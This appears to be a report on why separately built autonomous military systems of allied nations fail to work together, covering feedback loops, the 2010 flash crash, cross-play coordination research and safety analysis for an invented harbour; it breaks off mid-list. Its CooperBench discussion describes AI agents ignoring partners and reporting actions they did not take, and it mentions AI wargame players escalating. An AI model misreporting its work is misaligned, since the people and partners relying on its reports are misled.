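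Some loops swing back and forth instead of growing in one direction. Suppose a boat and the drone escorting it are each programmed to keep 100 metres apart, and the gap shrinks to 80. Each moves 20 metres away, so the gap becomes 120. Each then moves 20 metres closer, which returns it to 80. Either machine alone would have corrected the gap in one step, but because both make the full correction, they overshoot every time, and will keep doing so until one of them moves less or leaves the correction to the other.

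### The stock market crash of May 2010

The best-documented feedback loop between separately built automated systems occurred in finance. On 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4% on the day, fell another 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

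At 2:32 p.m., a large mutual fund group began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first batches and soon began reselling them. The reselling increased the volume, so the program sold faster. At the worst point, the high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

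The 9% works like the gain in a feedback loop: ignoring all other trading, the program's sales grow if each contract it sells leads to more than about 11 trades in the next minute, because 11 × 0.09 is roughly 1. The program used volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, but the regulators' staff warned that volume is an unreliable sign of this in a volatile market. Sharp manoeuvring is a similarly unreliable sign of a threat to a boat.

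At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause interrupted the reactions for long enough that buyers returned, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it continued afterwards, selling the remaining 40,000 or so in the next six minutes while prices climbed. So it may be possible to end a loop without identifying the system that started it or switching that system off.

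The pauses that individual firms had built into their systems had the opposite effect. When prices moved too far, many firms' programs stopped trading so that people could check for bad data or unexpected risks. Each stop was sensible on its own, but many happened at once, and a significant number of firms then withdrew from the market completely, leaving some shares with almost no buyers. Some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000. Afterwards the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60% or more away from those of minutes earlier.

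The staff's account is incomplete. In 2015 American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said these orders had contributed to the imbalance that day. An enemy who understood the harbour loop could similarly set it off with a few well-timed decoys.

The same mechanism can operate in war, since it needs only automated systems that react to each other faster than people can follow. The remedy is harder to apply. All trading in that contract passed through one exchange, which could halt everybody at once, but no equivalent body can halt both Nation B's drone and Nation C's gun. Pausing the harbour's defences would also leave it exposed to attack. And the markets could cancel trades afterwards, whereas weapons fire can't be undone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly contrasts crashes, which cost only money, with weapons that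 could escalate violence before humans intervene.

Even in finance, the success may have been partly luck. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke at the same time. The circuit breakers meant to halt the whole market did not trigger that day because prices never crossed their thresholds.

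### When every system goes to its safe state

The same thing could happen in the harbour if an enemy jammed the radio links there. Suppose Nation A's boats stop where they are when they lose contact, and Nation B's drones fly straight home at 25 metres a second to a landing pad behind the breakwater. Nation C's gun falls back on its own radar and the last list of friendly aircraft it received. Each response is reasonable on its own, but together they leave boats stopped in the channel and send several small drones towards the gun. The drones are flying fast enough for the gun's rules to allow it to fire, and the gun can't check by radio whose they are.

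It would help if the drones circled over open water instead, or if their route home avoided the gun's field of fire. Nation B can choose a better response only if it knows where the gun is and what it does without a link. One jammer, power cut or faulty satellite signal can put all the systems into their safe states, so an analyst should ask what happens when they enter those states together, not just whether each state is safe.

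Competition can cause trouble even when no system has lost communications or made an error. If a boat and a drone each pick one of two contacts at random, they choose the same one half the time. If both are programmed to follow the nearest contact and they start close together, they will choose the same one nearly every time, so a sensible rule can work worse than random choice when both systems use it. Systems can also compete over radio links. If the boats' transmitters interfere with the drones', and each group responds by raising its power, both may end up at full power with neither link better than before.

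### Two munitions and one vehicle

*Lessons in Learning* (2025), a report by Josh Wallin for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, centres on disagreement about a target. It opens with a fictional scenario set in 2035. A surveillance drone over eastern Europe spots what looks like a tank among trees, and a commander sends two loitering munitions from different manufacturers to check and strike it. One classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank. The other classifies it, with high certainty, as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents them from contacting a human, their batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move.

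Wallin considers several ways to decide. The munitions could defer to the surveillance drone, on the assumption that it has the best sensors. They could call off the attack if any system leaves doubt about whether the target is hostile. Or each could follow its own logic, in which case one might attack a vehicle that the other classifies as full of friendly soldiers.

None of these is obviously right, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose three in four vehicles in the area are hostile, and each munition is correct 90% of the time. Their opposite classifications cancel out, so the chance that the vehicle is hostile is still three in four, and an attack would have a one in four chance of hitting friendly troops. If the surveillance drone is just as accurate and also identifies the vehicle as hostile, that chance rises to about 96%. But if the drone uses the same classifier as the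 first munition, its sighting may add almost nothing, because it could be making the same mistake for the same reason.

Calling off the attack whenever one system objects protects friendly troops best, but larger groups will wrongly spare real targets more often. Two munitions with these error rates would wrongly spare a real tank 19% of the time, and ten would do so 65% of the time. The systems' stated confidence is also hard to compare. One maker's 95% may mean that the munition is right 19 times out of 20, while another's may be an untested score on a scale from 0 to 100.

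Communication does not solve this problem, because the munitions could exchange their classifications perfectly and still have no instructions for what to do next. Wallin argues that conflicts between autonomous systems have dimensions that conflicts between crewed platforms lack. According to CNAS's announcement of Wallin's report, pilots can draw on intuition, training and conversation, whereas autonomous systems must be programmed in advance to coordinate, even if they come from different vendors. The report therefore recommends behavioural standards as well as common message formats.

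The scenario is fictional, but crewed forces already have a version of the problem. *Navy Interoperability*, from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, describes a hypothetical case in which a destroyer, a radar aircraft and a fighter share data on one approaching jet. Their screens show different positions, courses or identities for the jet, and one screen shows two jets. None of the officers knows that the others see a different picture. Wallin's munitions, by contrast, can at least detect that they disagree.

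### When agreement is misleading

Agreement can be as dangerous as disagreement, because an operator or a program may take it for confirmation. Suppose one small flying object in 50 near the harbour is an attack drone and the rest are gulls. The camera on Nation B's drone raises an alert for 80% of attack drones and 4% of gulls. After one alert, the chance of a real attack is

0.8 / (0.8 + 49 × 0.04) ≈ 29%

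The alert goes to the gun directly and also to Nation A's boats, which pass it on to the gun. If the gun's software assumes that these are two independent sightings, it calculates

0.8² / (0.8² + 49 × 0.04²) ≈ 89%

If the gun fires at anything above 80%, it will shoot at the gull, and at whatever friendly aircraft is behind it, even though only one camera detected anything. Every message accurately reported what its sender had received or detected. Nation C can prevent the double counting if each report carries a label identifying the original sensor and the boats keep that label when they forward the report. The label would not help if the first report was wrong and the gun gave that single report too much weight.

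Systems that share a model can agree on a wrong answer even if they exchange no messages. If the boats, the drones and the gun each misidentify 1% of objects independently, at least one of them is wrong about 3% of objects, but they are almost never all wrong together. If they use the same classifier on similar images, all three misidentify the same 1% of objects and never disagree. Each system's error rate is 1% in both cases, so a test that reports only each system's accuracy will not reveal the difference.

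If allies all bought the same classifier, they would avoid most disagreements like the one in Wallin's scenario, and fewer objects would be misclassified by any of their systems. But each error would affect the whole harbour at once, with no conflicting result to alert the crews. Separate classifiers would disagree more often but would less often all be wrong together. They seem the better choice for a weapon that can hold fire during a disagreement, provided that their makers did not train them on the same images.

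### What wargames and simulations add

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame about interacting autonomous forces and published the results in 2020. The lead author, Yuna Wong, described its design in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all sides had autonomous systems and AI. The designers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause escalation to happen just as fast.

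Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. Her team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring much. Instead the conflict grew until it killed people, and after the first deaths "it was a different game". RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the full report by Wong and her colleagues, lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the game's main results. Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not realise how threatening the action will look to the other.

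A more important result for the harbour is that the players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve and commitment. If Nation A did this during a crisis by switching its boats to a more aggressive mode, their response might rise from 1.0 to 1.2 times the threat score. The loop gain would then rise from 0.9 to 1.08, and a combination that had been stable in every joint exercise would become unstable. Analysts should therefore calculate the loop gain for every mode that a commander can select.

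The game is weak evidence about how often such things would happen. RAND calls its report exploratory and recommends further games with other scenarios. The machines were imaginary, so their behaviour reflected what people in 2020 thought such machines would do. The main findings also concern escalation between opponents. Japan and South Korea were on the American side, but RAND's key results don't include any case of one ally's machines harming another's.

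No simulation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have filled that gap by putting separately built autonomous forces from several allies together. Recent work has mostly had language models play national leaders or their advisers, which tests strategic choices rather than the reactions of boats and guns. The results are also hard to interpret. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that AI players escalate because of the objectives a game gives them rather than a disposition in the models, but acknowledges that its three cases, with a few runs each, cannot separate the two explanations. Its games differed in at least two ways from an earlier set by a researcher named Payne, and it leaves open which difference mattered.

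Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that when different kinds of AI and human agents interact, failures become harder to observe, to attribute to a cause and to stop. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis and offer no simulation. The 2010 crash is better evidence that failures are hard to attribute. The regulators' staff had trading records and interviews with many of the firms, but still took almost five months to publish their findings.

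### Emergent behaviour or an ordinary fault

Engineers and policymakers often call any trouble of this kind emergent behaviour. Daniel Trusilo, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, limits the term to behaviour that arises from interactions between a system's parts and is hard to predict from the parts themselves. Emergence can also be useful. Trusilo points out that the individual drones in a swarm may become less predictable while the swarm becomes more reliable, because an enemy finds the swarm harder to defend against.

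An integration fault is a more mundane problem in which two systems don't fit together because somebody used the wrong code, unit, message format or assumption. An engineer who compared the two designs would find the mismatch. The Black Hawk crews in 1994 had the wrong identification code set and radios that could not reach the fighters. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded the codes that every coalition aircraft used. If the anonymous account of the 2025 boat collision is right, the poor communication between onboard and external software was also an integration fault.

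On this evidence, a sceptic can fairly say that most of the recorded accidents were integration faults, with human error mixed in. Calling them emergent may even do harm, if it makes a missing code sound like an unavoidable property of complex systems. The prediction of sudden wars started by machines also rests mainly on argument so far. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, for example, mentions "flash wars" among the possible new risks from AI and says that the speed of autonomous weapons could lead to inadvertent escalation. If the sceptic is right, allies should spend their money first on comparing codes, message formats and operating modes, which is cheap and finds many faults before anyone builds a simulation.

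That would not have caught everything. The Patriot's ghost tracks appeared only when several radars worked close together, and the 2010 crash did not require a mismatch between the traders' systems, which exchanged orders as intended. There is also reason to expect the balance to change, because in most of the military cases a person stood between one system and the next. People make mistakes of their own, but they usually react slowly enough to damp a fast feedback loop. CNA's *Insights for the Third Offset* predicted in 2017 that the Pentagon's existing interoperability problems could be even more significant for autonomous systems.

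Which of the two categories a behaviour falls into also depends on what engineers know. The harbour loop looks emergent to Nation A, whose boats start to swerve wildly for no reason that its engineers can find in their own code. Someone with both countries' numbers could predict the swerving by multiplying them. Much of what allies would experience as emergent behaviour may be of this kind, hard to predict only because the countries don't share their numbers.

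## Why agents trained separately fail to coordinate

Suppose Nation B also brings uncrewed boats to the invented harbour. Nation A's boats learned in a simulator to turn right when they meet another boat head-on, and Nation B's learned to turn left. Boats from the same fleet always pass each other safely. But when a boat from Nation A meets one from Nation B, both swerve to the same side of the channel and collide.

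Two boats meeting head-on pass safely if both turn right or both turn left, so training initially favors neither direction, and chance decides which one a fleet learns. If a few boats happen to turn right more often, turning right becomes the better choice for the boats they meet, and soon the whole fleet does it. A fleet trained separately could learn to turn left. Human sailors avoid this problem because international rules require both vessels to turn right, and engineers could program that rule into the boats. But a fleet picks up many habits in training, and its engineers may not know about most of them.

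Researchers call it self-play when an agent works with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with, and cross-play when agents trained separately must work together. Let S(A, B) be the average score when Nation A's agent takes the first role in a task and Nation B's takes the second. Nation A's self-play score is S(A, A), and the cross-play score of the two countries is

(S(A, B) + S(B, A)) / 2

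If a safe pass scores 1 and a collision 0, both fleets have a self-play score of 1 and their cross-play score is 0. If Nation B's boats had learned to turn right, the self-play scores would be the same, but the cross-play score would be 1. So a perfect self-play score doesn't predict the cross-play score. If there are k equally good conventions and each country's training settles on one at random, the probability that n countries all settle on the same one is 1/kⁿ⁻¹. For three countries, that is one in four with two conventions and one in 100 with ten.

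### The Hanabi experiments

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. They can give a limited number of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Because hints are scarce, good players give them extra meanings.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents to play the cooperative card game Hanabi, using one of the best methods of the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 when the researchers paired them with each other. In one pairing, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

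The remedy, other-play, prevents an agent from relying on arbitrary conventions. Colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so the training software shuffles the colour names separately for each player. A private code based on a particular colour then fails, and the agent has to learn a way of playing that works however the colours are named.

The equivalent for the boats is to show each one a mirror image of the channel half the time. Suppose passing at speed scores 10 points, a collision loses 10, and slowing down to pass safely scores 6. (These and all the harbour figures below are invented.) A boat that always turns right meets a partner that turns left half the time, so it averages zero. Slowing down still scores 6, so the boats learn to slow down. They score 4 points less than a fleet that has agreed on a side, but they can pass any boat trained the same way.

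In Hanabi, other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left self-play scores almost unchanged. When agents also learned to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, the cross-play score rose to 22.07. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each type of agent. The members averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

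Other-play has two main weaknesses. Its designers must know in advance which features are interchangeable, which is easy for card colours but much harder for the features of a harbour. Agents can also develop private codes that the shuffling doesn't disrupt. For example, one of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

### Results since 2025

Since then, researchers have nearly solved the problem in Hanabi. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used a standard learning method that gives agents a small bonus for keeping their choices varied during training, and made the bonus about five times larger than in their comparison runs. With a large bonus, no agent commits itself early to an arbitrary code, so its partner never learns to depend on one. After training, each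 agent simply takes the action it rates most probable. The average scores were:

| Players | Small bonus, self-play | Small bonus, cross-play | Large bonus, self-play | Large bonus, cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

In the small-bonus columns, self-play scores barely change as players join, while cross-play scores fall from 15.45 with two players to almost zero with four. Two allies' systems could therefore coordinate tolerably well until a third ally's system joins and coordination breaks down.

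Forkel and colleagues also proved that, under idealised conditions, a large enough bonus always leads separately trained agents to the same behaviour in any cooperative game. But that behaviour may be useless, since boats that never left their moorings would also have equal self-play and cross-play scores. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

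Most of these experiments compare agents that share the same code and differ only in the random numbers at the start of training. Real allies would write their own code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by training other-play agents for Yokai with 22 versions of the software. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents played badly even in self-play. Among the rest, cross-play averaged 4.89 points between agents from the same version and 4.85 between agents from different versions, not a meaningful difference.

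That is encouraging, but one team wrote all 22 versions, and every version used other-play. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting agents to work together at their first meeting when their designers have agreed only on a training method. Nations A and B could agree on a method without sharing any code, but they would still have to tell each other how they train their systems and trust each other to keep to the agreed method.

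Ad hoc teamwork drops that assumption. An agent joins partners it knows nothing about, who may have learned by any method, and adapts to them as it goes. This is closer to what happens in a coalition formed at short notice, but the results are harder to judge. *JaxAHT* (2026), which introduces a software library for this research, explains that the field has had no standard set of test partners, so researchers design their own and nobody can compare results across papers. Ad hoc teamwork therefore has no record score comparable to the 24.45 in Hanabi. Researchers usually train an agent with a large and varied population of partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) says such agents have limited ability to adapt to partners unlike those they met in training.

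### Language-model agents

Armed forces also want to use AI agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, for planning and staff work. In June 2026, according to NDTV, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department was building an "interoperable network of AI agents" to get better information to commanders faster. If allies build similar networks, an agent that schedules Nation A's patrols may have to work with one that schedules Nation B's flights. Language models have learned a great deal about human conventions and can send each other questions, so they might seem able to avoid the boats' problem.

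*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models from several developers in nine simple cooperative games. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and her partner Bob must guess which it is. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair a total of 5. Because the two have never agreed what the light means, removing the wall is the best choice.

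Many of the models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that neither meaning was better than the other and then decided that "on" usually means cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that the natural meaning was dog. The researchers also had models write programs to play both roles, and combined halves of different programs:

| Who plays Alice and Bob | Average score | Games that ended at zero or below |
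| --- | --- | --- |
| Two halves of one program | 9.75 | 0% |
| Programs written separately by the same model | 2.41 | 37% |
| Programs written by different models | −0.51 | 51% |

Many of the programs relied on alphabetical order, matching cat with the first signal and dog with the second, but they differed in which signal they put first. Some put "on" first, although "off" comes first alphabetically. Others put "off" first because they treated it as 0 and "on" as 1. The order of the animals also depends on the language. In German, the word for dog (*Hund*) comes before the word for cat (*Katze*), so two allies working in their own languages could apply the same rule and get opposite codes.

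Buying the same model would not necessarily help. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time when it had no information about its partner. When the researchers told it that Bob was another copy of itself, this fell to about 5%, and it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. More capable models weren't reliably better. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall between 6% and 11% of the time, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 0% to 74% with more reasoning.

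Another game resembles the two boats. Two agents start at opposite ends of a tunnel that narrows in the middle and must swap places, losing a point for every turn they take. Hayler and colleagues based it on a video of two Waymo driverless cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. Yielding works well with a human driver, who will go ahead, but two cars that yield to each other get stuck. Programs written by different models took about 22 turns on average, compared with about 11 for two halves of one program. Agents that chose each move as they went did much better, and almost never failed when paired with copies of themselves.

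The light and the tunnel allow almost no communication. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes where agents could talk freely. Two agents each had a map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move. Most of the models could solve the mazes alone, but nearly all did worse when working with a copy of themselves.

Some failures came from basic misunderstandings. In one conversation, an agent gave positions as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. Neither noticed at first, because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. The planning agents of Nations A and B could make the same mistake on a harbour map divided into 200-metre squares. A rehearsal that sends a boat and a drone to meet at square (4,4) would succeed despite the mistake. If the first real task is at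 (2,5), the drone would fly to (5,2), about 850 metres away.

When the paired models differed in strength or came from different developers, the result often depended on which one spoke first. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. In one conversation that GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 copied its partner's vague style instead of correcting it. Some mixed pairs did worse than either model did with its own copy. But Grok 3 mini did well with partners from other developers, partly because it challenged their mistakes.

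Longer tasks leave more room for misunderstanding. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add its own feature to a separate copy of the same software while exchanging messages with its partner. The researchers then merged the two versions and tested both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent adding both features. On a smaller set of tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, so differences between developers can't explain the pairs' low success rate. Coding agents have improved since these models came out in 2025, and the 25% figure is probably out of date, but the cat-and-dog results are a reason not to assume that the gap between pairs and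 single agents has closed.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced the number of clashing edits but did not significantly raise the success rate, because agents agreed on who would change which lines and not on what the changes should do. Two staff agents could similarly agree on who writes which paragraph of a joint plan and then use different time zones. The researchers read through 50 failures and sorted them by cause:

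| Cause | Share | Invented equivalent in the harbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent ignores what its partner said it would do | 42% | Nation A's agent announces that boats will cross the channel at 02:00, and Nation B's agent schedules low flights there at 02:00 |
| An agent doesn't do what it promised | 32% | Nation B's agent reports that it has moved its drones out of the gun's field of fire, but it hasn't |
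| Agents fail to exchange information | 26% | Nation C's agent asks which drones are flying tonight, gets no answer and carries on |

Human staff might not catch these errors. An officer who checked only Nation A's plan would find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake lies in how it fits with Nation B's.

### What carries over to allied forces

The difference between self-play and cross-play carries over most directly to military systems, because it doesn't depend on card games or mazes. Any system that learns by practising with its own side can pick up habits that its partners don't share, and its own side's tests will not reveal them. The scores don't carry over, so a cross-play score of 2.52 in Hanabi can't be used to estimate how often two navies' boats would collide.

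Allies also have some advantages over the agents in these experiments. Zero-shot coordination is a deliberate worst case in which partners meet without preparation. Nations A and B can hold exercises and compare their designs, and can keep their boats apart until they have done both. In the cat-and-dog game, even giving both models the same short instruction not to rely on arbitrary conventions led every pair to the safe choice.

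In other ways, military cooperation is harder than the games, in which both players know the rules and share a single score. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the vast majority of research on ad hoc teamwork assumes the agent and all its partners have the same reward. Allies have different rules of engagement and bear different losses. Suppose Nation C values shooting down an attack drone at 10 points and counts a mistaken shot at a friendly drone as a loss of 20. Firing is then worthwhile if the gun estimates a more than 67% chance that its target is hostile. Nation B, which owns the friendly drones, counts a mistake as a loss of 100, so it would want that estimate to be at least 91%. If the estimate is 80%, the gun would fire under Nation C's rule, although Nation B would want it to hold fire. Better training can't settle this, because the two governments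 disagree about how bad a mistake is.

Players in these games also never have to wonder whether their partner is an enemy, and sometimes the best strategy depends on trust. In another game that Hayler and colleagues used, Bob controls a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and only Alice can see which. If she jumps, Bob should conclude that it is a trampoline and pull the lever, because she would have no reason to jump for a tiger. Several language models made this inference. In the harbour, a system that assumes a partner has a good reason for strange behaviour would be easy to deceive. An enemy drone could circle one of Nation A's boats just as Nation B's surveillance drones do, and the gun might not fire.

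Khatua and colleagues suspect that their agents often ignored what partners told them because developers train language models to be wary of claims they can't check. They suggest that agents should make promises in a form their partners can verify. This seems even more important for allied forces, whose agents must trust some messages to cooperate at all but could be deceived if they trusted every one.

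## Agreeing common rules before allied systems meet

Nations A, B and C don't have to let their machines meet as strangers. Before sharing the harbour, their planners can work through four steps:

1. List every system that will be in the area.
2. Write down what each system's designers assumed about the others.
3. Search for combinations of behaviour that could cause harm.
4. For each dangerous combination, keep the systems apart, give them a shared rule, or put them under joint control.

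The list of systems should include unarmed and visiting craft as well as weapons, because the rules do not protect a system that is left off it. Each entry needs operating times, which the 1994 schedule for northern Iraq lacked for the Black Hawks. It also needs the software version and the modes a commander can select, because changing either can make a safe combination of systems dangerous.

Designers rarely write down their assumptions about allies, so planners have to ask for them. In the harbour they might learn the following (all the harbour figures in this section are invented):

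| System | What its designers assumed | What the ally's system does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nation A's boats | No friendly aircraft flies below 30 metres | Nation B's drones descend to 15 metres to inspect a boat |
| Nation B's drones | Nobody fires inside the harbour without calling first | Nation C's gun fires automatically at night |
| Nation C's gun | Every friendly aircraft answers an identification query | Nation B's drones are too small to carry the equipment |

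Each row describes a mismatch that someone could find in an afternoon by comparing two design documents. Other dangers appear only in particular circumstances, and finding them takes a more systematic search.

### Searching with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is one method for that search. Nancy Leveson, who with John Knight ran the 1986 experiment on independently written programs, later developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts use STPA to look for control actions, such as commands, that are unsafe in some context, even when the equipment works as designed. With older methods, they typically consider what happens if each component breaks, which would miss the harbour accident because nothing broke.

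The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, in this case the loss of friendly craft and a successful attack on the harbour. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. Nation C's crew can order the gun to hold fire, and the gun sends them its radar picture. Nation B's control room steers the drones and knows where they are. The lack of a line between that control room and the gun is an early sign of danger.

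Next, the analysts take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe to perform it, to omit it, to time it wrongly, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the action "gun opens fire", three of the answers are:

| Unsafe case | Constraint |
| --- | --- |
| The gun opens fire on one of Nation B's drones as it dives to inspect a boat | The gun must not open fire on anything within 100 metres of a friendly drone's last reported position |
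| The gun opens fire on a real attacker with one of Nation A's boats behind it | The gun must not open fire unless the whole path of its rounds is clear of boats, including the part beyond the target |
| The gun opens fire on a real attacker too late, because it is waiting to learn whether the target is friendly | Nation B must answer a query within five seconds, and the gun must have a fixed rule for when no answer comes |

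The 100-metre radius allows for delays in position reports and for sensor errors. If a drone dives at 25 metres a second and reports its position every two seconds, and each report takes a second to arrive, the latest report can be three seconds old and the drone 75 metres from its reported position. Errors in the radar and satellite navigation add another 25 metres. If Nation B sent reports every half-second and cut the delay to half a second, a 50-metre radius would be enough. A smaller radius is better because the radius also protects an attacker flying close to a friendly drone.

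The five seconds depend on how far away the gun can detect an attacker. If it detects one at 1,200 metres, must hit it at least 400 metres out, and the attacker flies at 40 metres a second, the gun has 20 seconds. The engagement takes three, which leaves 17 for checking, enough for three attempts of five seconds each.

The first and third constraints conflict when Nation B doesn't answer, because the gun must then either hold fire or shoot. STPA can identify this conflict but can't resolve it, so the three governments have to agree on the rule in advance and tell their crews.

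In the last step, the analysts ask how each unsafe case could come about. The drone might have a slow clock, use a different coordinate system, or lose its link just as it dives. The link failure leads to a constraint on Nation B, not Nation C: a drone that can't report its position must not dive within range of the gun. Nation B's engineers would have had no reason to write that rule if they had studied only their own drones.

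STPA gives no probabilities, so planners can't use it to decide which of 50 unsafe cases to fix first. It also covers only what is in the diagram, so analysts will miss a visiting helicopter that nobody drew. The number of contexts grows quickly too. Ten types of system with four modes each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of modes. Checking pairs is feasible, since 45 pairs with 16 combinations each make 720, but the harbour accident depended on three systems together (a boat, a drone and a gun). Planners would do better to start with pairs and then follow each chain in which one machine's movement is another machine's input.

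### Keeping systems apart

The simplest remedy is to separate the systems by altitude or time, which works even if they can't communicate. Nation B could keep its drones above 120 metres while the gun engages only targets below 100 metres. Or the drones could fly in the first half of each hour, and the gun could switch to automatic fire in the second half.

Both sides must measure every boundary the same way. Many aircraft measure height by air pressure, which near sea level falls by about one hectopascal for every eight metres of climb. If Nations B and C set their instruments for surface pressures five hectopascals apart, their height readings will differ by about 40 metres, twice the margin in the example. Boundaries in time need synchronised clocks. Rounds that miss their target can also travel beyond the gun's sector.

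Separation also has military drawbacks. The drones can't inspect boats from 120 metres if they need to be at 15, and an enemy who learns the boundary can fly above it. So separation suits systems that have no reason to meet, but inspecting the boats is part of the harbour drones' job.

### Identifying friends

If the systems must operate together, each needs to know which others are friendly. A valid reply to an encrypted IFF query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply doesn't show that it is hostile. Suppose Nation B fits transponders that answer 95% of queries, and in one night the gun queries 40 friendly drones and one attacker. On average, two friendly drones and the attacker will fail to reply, so two-thirds of the silent aircraft are friendly.

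Allies can instead share tracks, a common list of objects with their positions and identities. This could protect a drone too small for a transponder, if its control room reports its position. The American command in the Pacific has recently moved in this direction. According to UA.News' *US Command Says It Has a Common Operational Picture with Partners*, a summary of Breaking Defense reporting, 2026 was the first year in which the command and its partners worked from a single picture on a multilateral network. Before that, it mainly had separate networks with individual partners. A common picture helps people plan an operation, but when there are only seconds to decide whether to fire a gun, its fire-control software needs the same information, recent enough to use. Jamming can also block shared tracks and IFF replies at the same time.

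### From messages to behaviour

A message standard fixes the format and meaning of what systems send each other. STANAG 4586, NATO's best-known message standard for uncrewed aircraft, defines five levels of interoperability. At level 1, an ally receives a drone's sensor data indirectly, and at level 5, its control station can fly the whole mission, including launch and landing. The levels describe how much of a drone an ally can use, but they do not cover what two drones should do when they meet.

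An article in War on the Rocks, by industry authors who declare a commercial interest, presents the USB connector as a model for autonomous systems, because its common standard for data and power lets devices from many makers work together. Such a standard is not enough for autonomous systems, which also need rules about which one gives way because, unlike a keyboard and a printer sharing a computer, they can collide.

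Behavioural standards are meant to supply such rules. CNAS compares them to the procedures that human operators learn in training, and wants them to cover matters such as automatically keeping one system's manoeuvres clear of another's fire. For the harbour, a short standard might read:

- A drone announces a dive and waits for the gun to acknowledge it.
- A boat under inspection holds its course unless it is about to hit something.
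- If the acknowledgement doesn't come, the drone stays up.

The second rule would also break the feedback loop between the boats and the drones.

Not every pair of systems needs this much agreement. In 2025 CNAS proposed a "system interoperability continuum", which classifies systems by how interoperable they are with each other instead of labelling each one interoperable or not. The pair seems the right unit of analysis. A boat and a drone may work well together while neither can safely share space with the gun, and the gun may not need to work with a submarine drone across the harbour at all. CNAS also suggests that programmes share modelling and simulation tools, on the theory that engineers who test against the same models will tend to build compatible systems even without coordinating directly. Sharing tools takes less work than negotiating a standard, but it works only if the shared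 models represent the allies' systems accurately.

### The airliner precedent

Civil aviation has had a working behavioural standard for more than 30 years. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is equipment aboard an airliner that queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. Several companies make it, to a common specification that covers the decision logic as well as the messages. If two equipped aircraft are on course to collide, it works roughly like this:

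1. Each aircraft's equipment divides the distance between them by their closing speed. Two airliners flying head-on at 250 metres a second each, and 17.5 kilometres apart, have 35 seconds left.
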